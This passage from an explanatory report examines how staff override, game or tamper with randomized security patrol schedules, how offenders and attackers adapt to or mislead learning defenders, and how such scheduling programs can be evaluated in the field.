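One explanation is that officers trusted the output. The police had praised the program at the end of its six-month trial, and it saved them the work of building schedules by hand. If this is right, the override is a safeguard that officers seldom need when the program works well.

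Pita and colleagues say that the option to overrule the program was important for building confidence in the system and getting the organisation to adopt it. They also say that security forces are unlikely to use a program every day if they can't adapt its schedules. On this view, officers needed to know they had the option, even if they hardly ever wanted to use it.

Both explanations could be true, and a low count doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't rule out a less favorable explanation, that officers accepted the roster on screen and then departed from it on patrol. To find out, an agency would need to compare the roster with what the officers did, and to know how often they had a good reason to object.

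### Schedules that felt like micromanagement

ARMOR's first schedules for dog patrols were very detailed, and the handlers disliked them. Pita and colleagues found that officers preferred a more abstract schedule, which left them some freedom to respond to events. The Coast Guard's boat crews had a similar reaction to an early version of PROTECT that planned patrols target by target. An and colleagues responded by grouping the targets into patrol areas, which also made the program easier to solve.

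Looser schedules are easier to follow, but they leave part of the randomising to the crew. Suppose a boat visits an area with three piers on 60% of days and has time to inspect two of them. If the crew picks the two at random, each pier is inspected on 40% of days. If the crew always skips the pier that is hardest to reach, the other two are inspected on 60% of days and that pier never is. The program would report 60% coverage of the area in both cases.

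The agency can keep the looser schedule and avoid this problem by giving the crew a random order for the piers and letting them depart from it. It should at least ask crews which targets they tend to skip.

Designers can also build staff habits into the model. For a counterterrorism exercise on the Los Angeles Metro, Delle Fave and colleagues gave each type of team a score for how well it would protect a station alone and alongside another team. Most teams scored 0.7 alone. Teams that usually worked alone scored 0 for joint work, and teams that worked only with others scored 0 alone and 0.75 for joint work.

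Delle Fave and colleagues explain that any joint score below 0.7 would have kept the first kind of team working alone, and that they chose 0 to make the intended behaviour clear. The zeros record how the teams liked to work, not how well they would perform. This was a reasonable way to get a schedule that 14 teams from several agencies would follow. But if a commander later used these scores to decide which teams to fund, a team with 0 for working alone would look useless without a partner. A rule against sending that team out alone would have the same effect on the schedule without putting a false number in the objective.

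### Sixty days without a patrol at four o'clock

Staff also need to believe that a random schedule is random. During a 60-day test of PROTECT, a Coast Guard user noticed that no patrol started at 4 am or 4 pm and asked whether the program was faulty. An and colleagues replied with a briefing on probability for non-specialists.

PROTECT draws each patrol's starting hour separately from its route, with an equal chance for every hour of the day. The chance that 60 draws all miss a particular hour is

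(23/24)⁶⁰ ≈ 7.8%

The expected number of unused hours, out of 24, is 24 × 0.078, or about 1.9. A 60-day schedule will use every hour only about 11% of the time and will miss two or more about 60% of the time, so the result the user saw was typical.

The question was still a good one, because the two missing hours were exactly 12 hours apart, which a mix-up between morning and afternoon might produce. A longer test can rule that out in a way that a briefing on probability can't. In 1,000 draws from a working program, the chance of missing a given hour is practically zero, so if 4 am never came up, the developers would know they had a bug.

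It would be a mistake to fill the gaps by making the program use every hour once before repeating any. Staff would find that schedule more convincing, but an observer who had seen 23 different starting hours would know the next one.

Short records of ARMOR's schedules look just as uneven. Pita and colleagues tracked five checkpoints during the same shift for two weeks. The police never used the fourth checkpoint in the first week, but it made up 14% of the checkpoints in the second week. The second checkpoint's share rose from 5% to 24%. An officer who saw only one of those weeks might well have concluded that the program was leaving out a road.

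### Patrols that get interrupted

A fare inspection patrol on the Metro follows the train timetable, so one delay can ruin the rest of the plan. If two officers spend 12 minutes writing a citation and trains come every six minutes, they miss two trains and reach every later stop at the wrong time. If each leg had a 10% chance of ending the plan, only 39% of patrols would reach the tenth leg, and stations that tended to come late in the plan would get far less coverage than intended.

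MOPSS, the department's later scheduling system, deals with this by planning for every situation a patrol might end up in. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability of each outcome. A situation is a place and a time, such as a certain station at 9.12, and the actions are to check passengers on a train or at a station. The system produces a policy, which gives the probability of taking each action in every situation, including those that officers reach only after a delay.

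The officers carry the policy on a phone. After an interruption, they press a button and get a new schedule that starts from where they are. If they are on a train, they have to get off at the next station first. After a delay of more than 30 minutes, the system generates an entirely new schedule.

The designers did not know how long delays would last, and modelling every possible length would have taken too much computation. They generated many versions of the model with delays of 6 to 30 minutes and found the best policy for each. They then ran 100,000 simulations to test each policy against all the versions, and kept the policy whose worst result was better than the worst result of any other.

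The Sheriff's Department tried the system on the Blue Line for 21 days in July and August 2013. A team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. On 11 days, they followed schedules from the game. On the other ten, they used a policy that also allowed for delays but chose its actions uniformly at random. The officers did not know which kind of schedule they were following.

Officers asked for a new schedule because of delays on 18 of the 21 days, and about once every 50 minutes overall. The average delay was 12 minutes and the longest was 20, so the model's range of delays was wide enough. Officers could rarely have followed a fixed two-hour plan to the end. Even with updates, one patrol ended after ten minutes because the officers made two arrests.

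Delle Fave and colleagues also expected officers to abandon schedules that seemed unproductive. They let the officers choose a more promising place and request a schedule from there, and they counted these voluntary changes separately from delays. The officers made eight voluntary changes, on eight of the ten days with random schedules, and none on the days with schedules from the game.

This is better evidence of trust than the low number of overrides at the airport, because the same trial shows that officers would deviate from a schedule they disliked. But they judged schedules by how many fare evaders they expected to catch. The game's schedules sent them to busier trains and stations, where they checked about 97 passengers per half hour, against 61 on the random schedules. A schedule that deterred evasion by covering quiet stations might have annoyed them as much as the random one did.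 Officers' approval shows that a schedule fits their idea of the job, which may differ from the agency's objective.

### Alleged changes to air marshals' flights

Staff may also change schedules for reasons unrelated to security. In *Investigation finds federal employee rearranged flights for air marshal trysts*, Sillers (2015) summarised a report by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation. The report alleged that an employee of the Federal Air Marshal Service had looked up marshals' files and flight schedules to find marshals to date, and had rearranged flights to meet them or as favours to others. More than 60 employees were reportedly under investigation, and officials were trying to find out whether high-risk flights had gone without marshals. The TSA, which runs the service, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

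Members of Congress discussed the matter at a hearing in September 2015 (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2016). The committee's chairman stated as fact that marshals had come off their assigned flights in 2012 for sexual encounters, though elsewhere he qualified the claim about altered schedules with "maybe" and "evidently". The senior Democrat attributed the claims to press reports, and the service's director declined to discuss open investigations. It's unclear how the case ended, so the altered schedules remain an allegation.

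There is no known link to IRIS, the service's scheduling program. According to Sillers, the employee's job was to coordinate delayed and missed flights, so any improper changes would probably have come after the service had chosen its flights, and a better objective wouldn't have prevented them.

Improper schedule changes are hard to spot when legitimate ones are frequent. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) reports that the Federal Air Marshal Service could change schedules at any time in response to new intelligence. The new priorities the service set in March 2018 added flights that it typically learned about only 72 hours ahead, and GAO found that changes to marshals' schedules then more than doubled.

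Randomising can make improper changes to a schedule even harder to notice. If the schedule ranks flights by risk, a missing marshal on a top-ranked flight stands out, but in a random schedule any single flight may lack a marshal by chance. An investigator can identify an improper change only by comparing the final schedule with a saved copy of the original draw.

### Meeting a target for fare checks

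If managers judge staff by a count, staff can raise the count without doing more of what the managers want. An example appears in the LA Metro Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Rail Fare Inspection Program* (2010), which audited the Sheriff's Department's ticket checks before the TRUSTS trials. A contract that took effect in July 2009 set goals of checking 10% of riders and bringing fare evasion below 2%, but the department's figures had already reached both.

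| Month | Riders checked | Number of checks | Invalid fares found | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 1.41% | 118,912 | 5,457 | 4.59% |
| May 2009 | 11.73% | 1,000,621 | 10,078 | 1.01% |

The auditors plausibly concluded that more checks had discouraged evasion. But the department also told them that the increase in checks came from sending teams to large stations, and evasion varied widely between stations. In a five-day operation that May, officers found that 0.36% of the people they checked at North Hollywood had invalid fares, compared with 10.70% at Crenshaw.

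Moving officers between two such stations can change the overall evasion rate even if riders behave the same. If officers check 1,000 people at each, the combined rate is 5.5%. If they check 1,900 at North Hollywood and 100 at Crenshaw, it is 0.9%. The department would then meet its evasion goal by avoiding the station with the most evaders. The 10% goal is also easy to reach at large stations, because officers can check many people without waiting for trains.

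The monthly figures fit this explanation as well as they fit deterrence, so they don't show how much of the fall in evasion was real. The department made about 882,000 more checks in May 2009 than in September 2008 but found only about 4,600 more invalid fares, about one for every 190 extra checks.

The auditors did not verify the counts, because officers had estimated some of them. They reported no falsification. They also made unannounced visits to stations and recorded 344 activities by the department's staff. In 28 of these (8%), they couldn't see that the person was working. Some staff, for instance, stood in a group and asked nobody for a ticket.

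Metro's managers replied in April 2010 that the department had banned this "clustering". The department was also having officers ride between stops instead of concentrating on hubs. The managers kept the 10% inspection standard and said the department was meeting it.

The audit shows that the department could meet both goals by checking people where it was easiest. It does not prove that anyone set out to game the target. Officers may have gone to busy stations because they thought that was the best way to deter evasion, and the TRUSTS model also favours places with many riders.

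Wildlife patrols could have a similar problem, though this is conjecture. A ranger whose managers count kilometres patrolled might stick to flat ground near the road, or log a visit that never happened. A false log would also distort the forecast. In the earlier example, two real visits that found no snares lowered the chance that a square contained any from 50% to 33%. If one of those visits was invented, the correct figure is 41%, and the program would send rangers there too rarely.

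### Changing the payoffs instead of the schedule

Tampering with the payoffs would be an effective way for staff to get a schedule they prefer, though none of these cases involves it. Suppose the supervisor who dislikes B enters its value as 2 instead of 4, for both attacker and defender. The program then assigns the patrol to A 69% of the time. If the attacker knows B's true value, the expected loss is about 2.5, about the same as when the supervisor moved one in four of B's patrols by hand.

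The false payoff is harder to detect, however, because the patrol follows the draw exactly and a test for patterns will find none. The predicted loss also falls from 2 to about 1.1, so a manager who looks only at the program's own score will think security has improved.

An honest official could make the same change, because B's value is partly a matter of judgement. Intent would be hard to prove without a record of who changed the value and why. GUARDS, the airport program, offers some protection by asking local staff for facts about an area while headquarters controls the formula. A supervisor can still misstate how many people use a building, but an inspector can check by counting them.

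### Safeguards

An agency needs to keep three versions of each schedule: the one the program drew, the one supervisors issued and the one the patrols carried out. Comparing the first two shows what supervisors changed, and comparing the last two shows which patrols were missed or shortened. The program should save the draw before anyone sees it, along with any later draws for the same day.

| What staff might do | What would reveal it |
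|---|---|
| Force or forbid a patrol | A log of constraints, with names and reasons |
| Draw again until the schedule suits them | A saved copy of every draw |
| Lower a target's value | A dated history of the inputs |
| Skip or shorten a stop | Phone locations and unannounced visits |
| Check tickets where it is easiest | Evasion rates from a fixed sample of stations |

Someone also has to review the logs of the hours staff work. In 2020, GAO found that the air marshal service was not comparing marshals' actual hours with its guidelines on shifts and rest. According to GAO, by August 2024 the service had developed reports with this information but had not used them to help manage its staff.

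Limits on overrides should be based on how much coverage a target loses rather than on the number of changes. Ten changes that remove the same checkpoint could leave a gap, while ten spread over ten roads may not matter. In the ARMOR example, the police might let C's chance of a checkpoint fall from 30% to 27% over a month before a senior officer has to approve any more changes. Urgent changes based on intelligence should go ahead at once and be reviewed afterwards.

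If staff know about a restriction in advance, they should enter it before the program solves the game. Suppose the patrol can't go to B on one day in five because of training. If staff send it to A instead on those days, B's coverage falls from 40% to 32%. If they enter the training first, the program can put the patrol at B on half of the remaining days, which restores the 40%. This works only if the attacker can't tell which days are training days, so training shouldn't always fall on a Friday.

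The people who benefit from a schedule change shouldn't be able to make it alone. One person could request the change, a second could approve it, and a third could review each month's changes for patterns, such as one employee who keeps getting the same route. Staff who handle late changes don't need access to colleagues' personnel files.

The air marshal service already separates duties in misconduct cases, with one TSA office investigating and another deciding on discipline. *The Federal Air Marshal Service Has Sufficient Policies and Procedures* (2017), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, judged these arrangements sufficient but did not test how well they worked. The process starts only after someone reports a problem or an inspection finds one. Requiring a second person to approve schedule changes could stop some improper changes before a flight leaves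 without its marshal.

Too many controls would bring back the complaints about micromanagement. If officers need three signatures to move a checkpoint, they may move it without asking, and the log will be wrong. The Metro's phone system is a good model for everyday changes because it made them easy to report. Officers pressed a button and got a usable schedule, and the researchers got a record of what had changed.

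## Dealing with adversaries who adapt or mislead

Attackers can change their methods whenever they learn something useful. It is hard to know how often terrorists do this, because their attacks are rare and agencies keep patrol schedules secret, and there appears to be no public record of a terrorist adjusting to ARMOR, IRIS or PROTECT. The best measurements of adaptation come from more common and less serious crimes, such as selling fish illegally and drunk driving. The evidence on attackers who deliberately mislead a program that learns from their behavior comes from theory and simulation.

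### Riders who track the inspectors

Fare evaders have shared inspectors' positions online for at least 15 years. The Local's *Fare dodgers turn to Facebook and Twitter to avoid ticket checks* (2011) describes groups in Hamburg, Munich and Berlin whose members posted where inspectors were and sometimes what they were wearing. The Munich group had about 13,700 members. The New Daily (2016) reported on a similar Facebook group in Melbourne. Information Age's *Popular app tracks Myki ticket inspectors* covers a newer Melbourne app that reached 10,000 downloads. The FreiFahren project in Berlin turns riders' Telegram messages into a live map.

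These accounts show that riders try to avoid inspectors, but not that they succeed. German transport officials told The Local that they expected little effect on ticket sales, since Hamburg alone had several hundred inspectors and no group could follow them all. Melbourne's transport authority said that evasion had fallen in recent years.

Even so, warnings could matter a lot to a program like TRUSTS. With a $1.50 fare and a $100 fine, a 1.5% chance of inspection is just enough to make a ticket worth buying. If an app helps a rider avoid half of the inspections, the expected fine falls to 75 cents, and evading the fare becomes cheaper than buying a ticket. The inspectors would still check as many people as before, so their schedule wouldn't show the change.

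### Fish sellers and drunk drivers

Two field trials measured how offenders adapt to enforcement. Neither used patrol software, but both compared predictable and unpredictable schedules.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied Chile's ban on selling hake, an overfished species, during its breeding month of September. In 2015 the fisheries agency inspected randomly chosen groups of street-market vendors, on either a regular or an unpredictable schedule. A vendor caught with fresh hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake, including at stalls that had none on display.

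Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls with hake for sale by 19 percentage points relative to markets without inspections. Regular inspections cut it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Vendors move between several markets during the week, and those inspected on a regular schedule sold more hake in the markets that inspectors didn't visit. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the agency chose which markets to visit within each group, partly for its own convenience.

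Vendors also learned what the inspectors would overlook. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding or freezing it. In markets far from any inspections, no vendors did either.

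Because of these tricks, an agency that counted only the fish its inspectors could see would have overstated the effect of its inspections. In markets with inspections alone, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 18 points. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included hidden and frozen fish, the fall was 13 points and no longer significant.

Vendors may have learned the loopholes faster when they were inspected more often. Weekly visits cut all hake sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A campaign that asked shoppers not to buy hake in September cut open sales by 13 points. Vendors who faced only the campaign had no inspector to fool, and they did not hide or freeze any fish.

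*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes the other trial, which randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to different kinds of drink-driving checkpoint or to a control group with none. Some stations always used the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated among their three best roads on random days.

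Night-time accidents fell by 35% around stations with rotating checkpoints, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Across both kinds of station, accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%. (The paper's abstract attributes these last two figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its results section does not.)

The number of drunk drivers caught at fixed checkpoints fell over time, but accidents showed no clear fall. This suggests that many drunk drivers had changed roads, though a police chief looking only at the number caught might have concluded that fewer people were driving drunk. At rotating checkpoints, the number caught each night stayed steady.

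However, drivers did not simply move to the next road. After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint on each station's second-best road. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer drunk drivers there than the control stations, even though they had never checked that road. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on one road became wary of others.

The best schedule also depends on what drivers already believe. In the researchers' simulations, the best campaign for drivers new to checkpoints lasted 100 days, to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police's strategy from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road.

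One model of how poachers adapt, SHARP, comes from experiments with human players. De Nittis and Trovò report that players who succeeded at one kind of target tended to choose similar targets in the next round, and those who failed tended to avoid them. SHARP scores each kind of target in each round as

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

and averages the scores over all rounds. Eight successes and two failures give 0.6. In a laboratory the researchers know every success. In a park, a poacher's successes include snares that rangers never found, so the score would be too low exactly where patrols work worst.

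### Planning around a security check

The designers of GUARDS, the airport program, expected attackers to look for loopholes as the fish sellers did. An airport area might have passenger screening, luggage screening and a perimeter patrol, but only enough staff for one at a time. Pita and colleagues considered a simple model in which each area faces one kind of attack, and that attack becomes less likely to succeed as staff add checks. A program with that objective would always pick the most effective check. If that check was passenger screening, an attacker could put a bomb in a suitcase or come in over the fence.

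GUARDS instead generates a separate threat for each set of checks that an attacker might plan to avoid. Three checks give eight threats, from avoiding nothing to avoiding all three. Avoiding a check takes the attacker extra time, money or skill.

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker if it gets past the check in place and −10 if it doesn't, and avoiding each check reduces the payoff by 4. The table shows the attacker's expected payoff.

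| Checks the attacker avoids | Passenger screening every day | One of the three checks at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| Passenger screening | 6 | −7.3 |
| Passenger and luggage screening | 2 | −4.7 |
| All three | −2 | −2 |

If staff always screen passengers, the attacker avoids that one check and gains 6. If the same number of staff choose a check at random, every plan has a negative payoff, so an attacker who can stay at home will do so.

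The result depends heavily on how much an attacker loses by avoiding a check. If the loss is 2 instead of 4, an attacker who avoids all three checks gains 4 even against the random schedule. These losses are hard to estimate because an agency has little evidence of how much trouble a terrorist would have switching from a suitcase to a vehicle. The agency also has to list the checks correctly. The fish inspectors could not have included freezing in such a model, because nobody had anticipated it.

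The sample payoffs that Pita and colleagues publish have another weakness. In one area, the defender loses 10 from a successful attack if the attacker avoided no checks, but only 8 if the attacker avoided one. This counts the attacker's extra effort as a benefit to the defender, though the damage is presumably the same. An agency that cares only about damage should subtract the effort of avoiding checks from the attacker's payoff and leave its own payoff unchanged.

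An attacker could avoid any combination of the checks in an area, so ten checks would give 1,024 possible threats, and listing them all would be slow. GUARDS groups checks that have the same effect and cost, and chooses among them at random. An attacker then gains nothing by avoiding one check in a group rather than another, so the program needs to consider only how many the attacker avoids in each group. In tests with four areas and three checks in each, this reduced the solving time from 177 seconds to less than one second.

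Pita and colleagues also compared plans in 20 random games with ten areas. Only the plan that allowed for avoidance gave the defender a positive average payoff. They scored all the plans against an attacker who avoids checks exactly as GUARDS assumes, so the plan that allowed for it was bound to come first. The test shows that ignoring avoidance can lower the defender's payoff if attackers behave this way, but not whether they do.

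### Misleading a program that learns

GUARDS relies on experts to say what attackers want. A program could instead try different schedules, observe which targets attackers choose, and infer their payoffs. But an attacker who knows about the experiment can choose targets to make the program infer the wrong payoffs.

In the two-target example, suppose the attacker gains 7 instead of 4 from an open B, while the defender still loses only 4 there. The defender knows its own losses but has to learn the attacker's values. If it learned the true value, it would split the patrol 50/50. The attacker would then expect to gain 3 from either target and, under the usual tie-breaking rule, would strike B. The defender's expected loss would be 1.5.

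If the attacker behaves as if B were worth 4, it strikes A whenever the patrol spends less than 60% of its time there, and B otherwise. The program then estimates B's value at 4 and sets a 60/40 split between A and B. An attacker who really valued B at 4 would be indifferent between the two targets at that split, so this attacker can strike B without revealing the deception. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.8.

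| Value the attacker pretends B has | Patrol time at A | Target that fits the pretence | Attacker's true gain | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the truth) | 50% | B | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 56% | B | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 60% | Either, so B | 3.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 69% | A | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Pretending that B is worth even less would draw more of the patrol to A, but it would backfire. At 69%, the defender would much rather face an attack on A than on B, so it would adjust the patrol slightly to make A the better choice for the attacker it thinks it faces. The real attacker would then have to strike the well-guarded A or drop the pretence.

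Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can always do best by making the game look zero-sum, provided it can imitate any set of payoffs in which a successful attack is better than a failed one. The defender then chooses its maximin plan, the one with the best worst case. It could have calculated that plan from its own losses without observing any attacks, so it has learned nothing useful from them.

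This limits the damage. In the example, the defender loses 2, which the 60/40 plan guarantees against any attacker. The deception removes the benefit of learning but leaves the defender no worse off than if it had never tried to learn. It would do more harm to an agency that also inferred its own losses from what attackers seemed to want. If the true loss at B was 7, that agency could lose 3.8, as in an honest error about B's value. This kind of lie can't harm a program like PROTECT's model of Boston, because it doesn't use attackers' choices to set its payoffs.

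Lying also reduces the attacker's payoff while the program is still experimenting, a loss that Gan and colleagues leave out. For example, the program might put the patrol at A 55% of the time. The attacker would prefer to strike B, worth 3.4, but has to strike A for 2.5 to keep up the pretence. Over ten such attacks, the attacker would lose 9 in total. At an extra gain of 0.8 per attack after the program had settled, the attacker would need 12 more attacks to make up the loss.

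A terrorist cell that plans a single attack has no use for misleading the defender, but the strategy could suit a smuggling gang that makes hundreds of trips. Independent poachers have less reason to try it, because each would bear the whole loss from a misleading choice and share the benefit with all the others.

### Making it pay to be honest

The defender can remove the incentive to lie by not always playing the plan that looks best. Suppose that whenever the program learns that B is worth 4 to the attacker, it puts the patrol at A 59% of the time instead of 60%. An attacker who valued B at 4 would now strictly prefer A, so the pretender has to strike A too and gains 2.1 instead of the 3 available from behaving honestly. If the attacker does value B at 4, the change lowers the defender's payoff by only 0.1.

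The attacker could respond by pretending that B is worth 4.2 and still gain about 3.7. The defender therefore needs a rule that covers every value it might learn, which Gan and colleagues call a policy. To judge a policy, they first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For each type of attacker, they then divide the defender's payoff under the policy by what it would have got from an honest attacker of that type. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios, and a score of 1 means that the defender loses nothing to deception.

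If the agency can list the possible attacker types, an algorithm can quickly find the best policy, under which no attacker gains by imitating another type. If the agency can't list them, it can randomise which of several tied targets it steers the attacker towards. An attacker that lies about its type then can't count on getting the target it wants. The randomisation doesn't affect honest attackers, because they value the tied targets equally.

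In simulations with random payoffs, ignoring deception made very little difference. It made a large difference only when the possible attacker types included a zero-sum attacker, whom every other type could benefit from imitating. Including one is realistic because an agency could hardly rule out an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible.

The method assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence forever. In the example where the patrol is at A 59% of the time, an attacker who stopped pretending could strike B and gain 3.7. The defender would then know about the deception, but knowing would not help if that attack was the only one that mattered.

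Birmpas, Gan and colleagues later showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) that followers can efficiently compute near-optimal lies in a much wider class of games. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-Myopic Agents* (2022), Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues studied defenders who react slowly to what they observe. If attackers care less about distant gains than immediate ones, this delay makes lying less worthwhile, but the defender also takes longer to respond to honest evidence.

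An agency can avoid manipulation by planning for a range of attacker payoffs instead of learning them. Gan and colleagues note that such methods are immune to manipulation but give weaker plans. The immunity holds only if the range doesn't come from records that attackers can influence.

### Patrol records that confirm the patrols

Data from a program's own patrols can also be misleading. Kar and colleagues note that rangers can collect data only where they patrol. A program that sends them to the places with the most recorded poaching will therefore keep getting the most records from those places.

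Suppose two areas, X and Y, have the same amount of poaching, and a patrol in either one has a 20% chance of finding a snare. By luck, rangers found six snares in X last year and four in Y. If the program divides the next 100 patrols in the same proportion, it sends 60 to X and 40 to Y. On average, those patrols find 12 snares in X and eight in Y, so X again appears to have more poaching.

A small real difference can grow in the same way. If poaching is slightly easier to find in X, so that each patrol has a 22% chance of finding a snare there and a 20% chance in Y, a program that starts with an even split will send about 72% of its patrols to X after ten years and 92% after 25.

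The main study of this effect is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues. They proved that it can happen when a program that forecasts crime for police learns from crimes that officers discover on patrol, and they reproduced it in simulations with data from Oakland, California. Adding crimes that residents report to the data weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Their remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes before the program learns from them, especially those from the places that officers visit most.

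In the park, dividing the snares found by the number of patrols has a similar effect. In the first example, 12 snares in 60 patrols and eight in 40 both come to 0.2 snares per patrol, so the false difference disappears. This works only if the program keeps sending some patrols to Y and snares are equally easy to find in both areas.

The study is limited as evidence about real patrols because its model treats crime rates as fixed, while real offenders may respond to the police. If patrols in X scare poachers away, finds there will fall and the program will send patrols back to Y. In Rajasthan, a program guided by the number of drunk drivers caught would probably have left the road with the fixed checkpoint after a few weeks, once drivers had learned to avoid it. A program may therefore keep sending patrols to one place or chase offenders from place to place, depending on how quickly offenders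 react.

Poachers could also exploit the records on purpose. As a hypothetical case, suppose that in the first example they leave ten old snares beside a path in X, where rangers are sure to find them. The records now show 22 snares in X and eight in Y, so a program that allocates patrols in proportion to these totals sends 73% of them to X. Patrols in Y fall by about a third, from 40 to 27. Dividing by the number of patrols doesn't help, because X now has 22 finds in 60 patrols, or 37%, against 20% in Y.

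### When the adversary knows the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals knows the measure and exploits it.

The inspectors in effect measured compliance by looking for fresh hake on display, so the fish vendors stopped displaying it. The decoy snares would work in much the same way, by changing the records that the program uses to judge where poaching is worst.

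The danger is that the program will count something as protection that an attacker can get around. If PROTECT counts a pier as protected whenever a boat passes, an attacker who has learned that crews rarely look underneath the pier can do better than the program predicts. An attacker's knowledge of the patrol odds is less of a problem, because a security game already allows for it.

Keeping the measure secret helps only for a while. The fish vendors learned what inspectors overlooked by watching them work, without seeing their instructions, and each visit gave them another chance to learn. An agency should therefore expect to change its checks as well as its schedule, for instance by having some inspectors open the coolers.

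It should also set aside some patrols whose locations don't depend on the records. If a park sends 20 of its 100 patrols to places chosen at random, with equal chances for X and Y, then Y will get at least ten patrols on average, however many decoys poachers leave in X. Rangers should record the finds from these patrols separately and note how old each snare looks. But some of the 20 will go to places with little poaching, and rangers who like to find snares may see these patrols as a waste of time.

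## Testing whether the objective works in the field

An agency can choose a sensible aim, value its targets carefully and still not know whether the resulting patrols make anyone safer. It can simulate attacks against the program's schedule and a rival one, but most simulations score both schedules with the payoffs the program used to produce its own, so they test the solver and not the objective.

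### Scoring a schedule with its own payoffs

In the two-target example, such a simulation scores the 60/40 split as better than a coin toss even when the agency has understated the loss from an attack on B so badly that the coin toss is the better plan. Running it more times wouldn't change that. The simulation can still catch bugs, because if the solver returned a 70/30 split by mistake, the simulated loss would be 2.5 instead of 2.

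Circular results can look like field results. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, changed the objective of PAWS, the wildlife program, so that it avoids places where the forecast is uncertain. They report that this increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but no ranger found those extra snares. The score for each square of the park became

chance of finding poaching × (1 − β × uncertainty)

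where β sets how cautious the plan is. They then compared a plan that maximised this score with one that ignored uncertainty, and they used the new score to judge both. The cautious plan couldn't lose.

Suppose rangers have a 50% chance of finding poaching in one square, with an uncertainty of 0.6, and a 40% chance in another, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With β = 1, the squares score 0.20 and 0.36, so the cautious plan sends rangers to the second square and appears 80% better by this score. Based on the forecast alone, though, those rangers would find poaching less often than if they had gone to the first.

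Simulations are more informative when they change an assumption. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) scored ARMOR's dog patrols against attackers who broke ties between equally attractive targets either at random or in the way worst for the police. The police's payoff hardly fell, so ties probably matter less at Los Angeles airport than in the small examples where they ruin a plan.

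Taylor and colleagues also multiplied all the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is less reassuring, because multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change which road matters most. The police are more likely to misjudge one road than to misjudge them all by the same factor.

### Too few attacks to count

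A field test replaces assumed payoffs with real outcomes, but terrorist attacks are too rare to provide much data. Suppose an airport has a 5% chance of an attack each year, and a program cuts that to 2.5%. Researchers would need about 900 combined years of records from airports with the program, and another 900 from airports without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

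Taylor and colleagues add that turning a security system on and off to measure its effect would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. Jain and colleagues argue that if police alternated between two schedules for six months or a year, attackers who watched during the trial would respond to a mixture of the two rather than to the schedule they would see if police adopted just one.

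### Checkpoints and flights

The main field data for ARMOR are the violations that police found at airport checkpoints. Jain and colleagues compare the 15 months before the program, from April 2006 to July 2007, with all of 2008. Police found 4 drug offences in the first period and 30 in the second, more than nine times the earlier monthly rate.

According to Taylor and colleagues, the police also went from staffing one checkpoint on any given day before ARMOR to several afterwards, because the security budget had grown. Jain and colleagues themselves warn against concluding much from the figures, since the number of checkpoints varied. Offences per vehicle searched would be a fairer comparison.

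Even that would not test ARMOR's objective, which concerns attacks on the airport. Someone who drives in with drugs probably hasn't studied the checkpoints, so catching that person is little evidence of how the schedule would fare against someone who had. Gun finds are more relevant. Police found guns at seven stops in January 2009, including one with 16 handguns and several rifles, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that potential attackers were being caught "at a high rate". But ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by then, or about 17,000 a month, so seven finds in a month is about one in 2,400 vehicles. Nobody knows how many armed drivers got through, and the list of finds contains no evidence that anyone caught with guns planned an attack.

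Senior airport police officers said ARMOR had made travellers safer, and Jain and colleagues regard its continued use as perhaps the most conclusive evidence in its favour. Experienced officers would probably notice an absurd schedule, but they can't observe deterred attacks any better than the researchers can. An agency may also keep a program mainly because it saves hours of work.

Even less evidence is available for IRIS. The air marshal service evaluated the program itself, concluded that the program met its requirements and began the pilot. It gave the developers no details. The requirements may have been that marshals could fly the tours and that outsiders couldn't predict them, and a program could meet both even if its flight values were badly wrong.

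### Boat patrols in Boston

The Coast Guard released more about PROTECT, and An and colleagues published charts of how often patrol boats visited each part of Boston's port on each day of the week, with the scale blurred for security. Before PROTECT, visits peaked on one day and nearly stopped on another, and a more valuable area could get more visits than a less valuable one on some days and fewer on others. After PROTECT, the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week.

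This is good evidence that crews carried out schedules that reflected the stated values, which matters because staff can easily undo a plan, but it doesn't show that the values were right. If the contractors had overrated a pier, the charts would show a lot of boats there.

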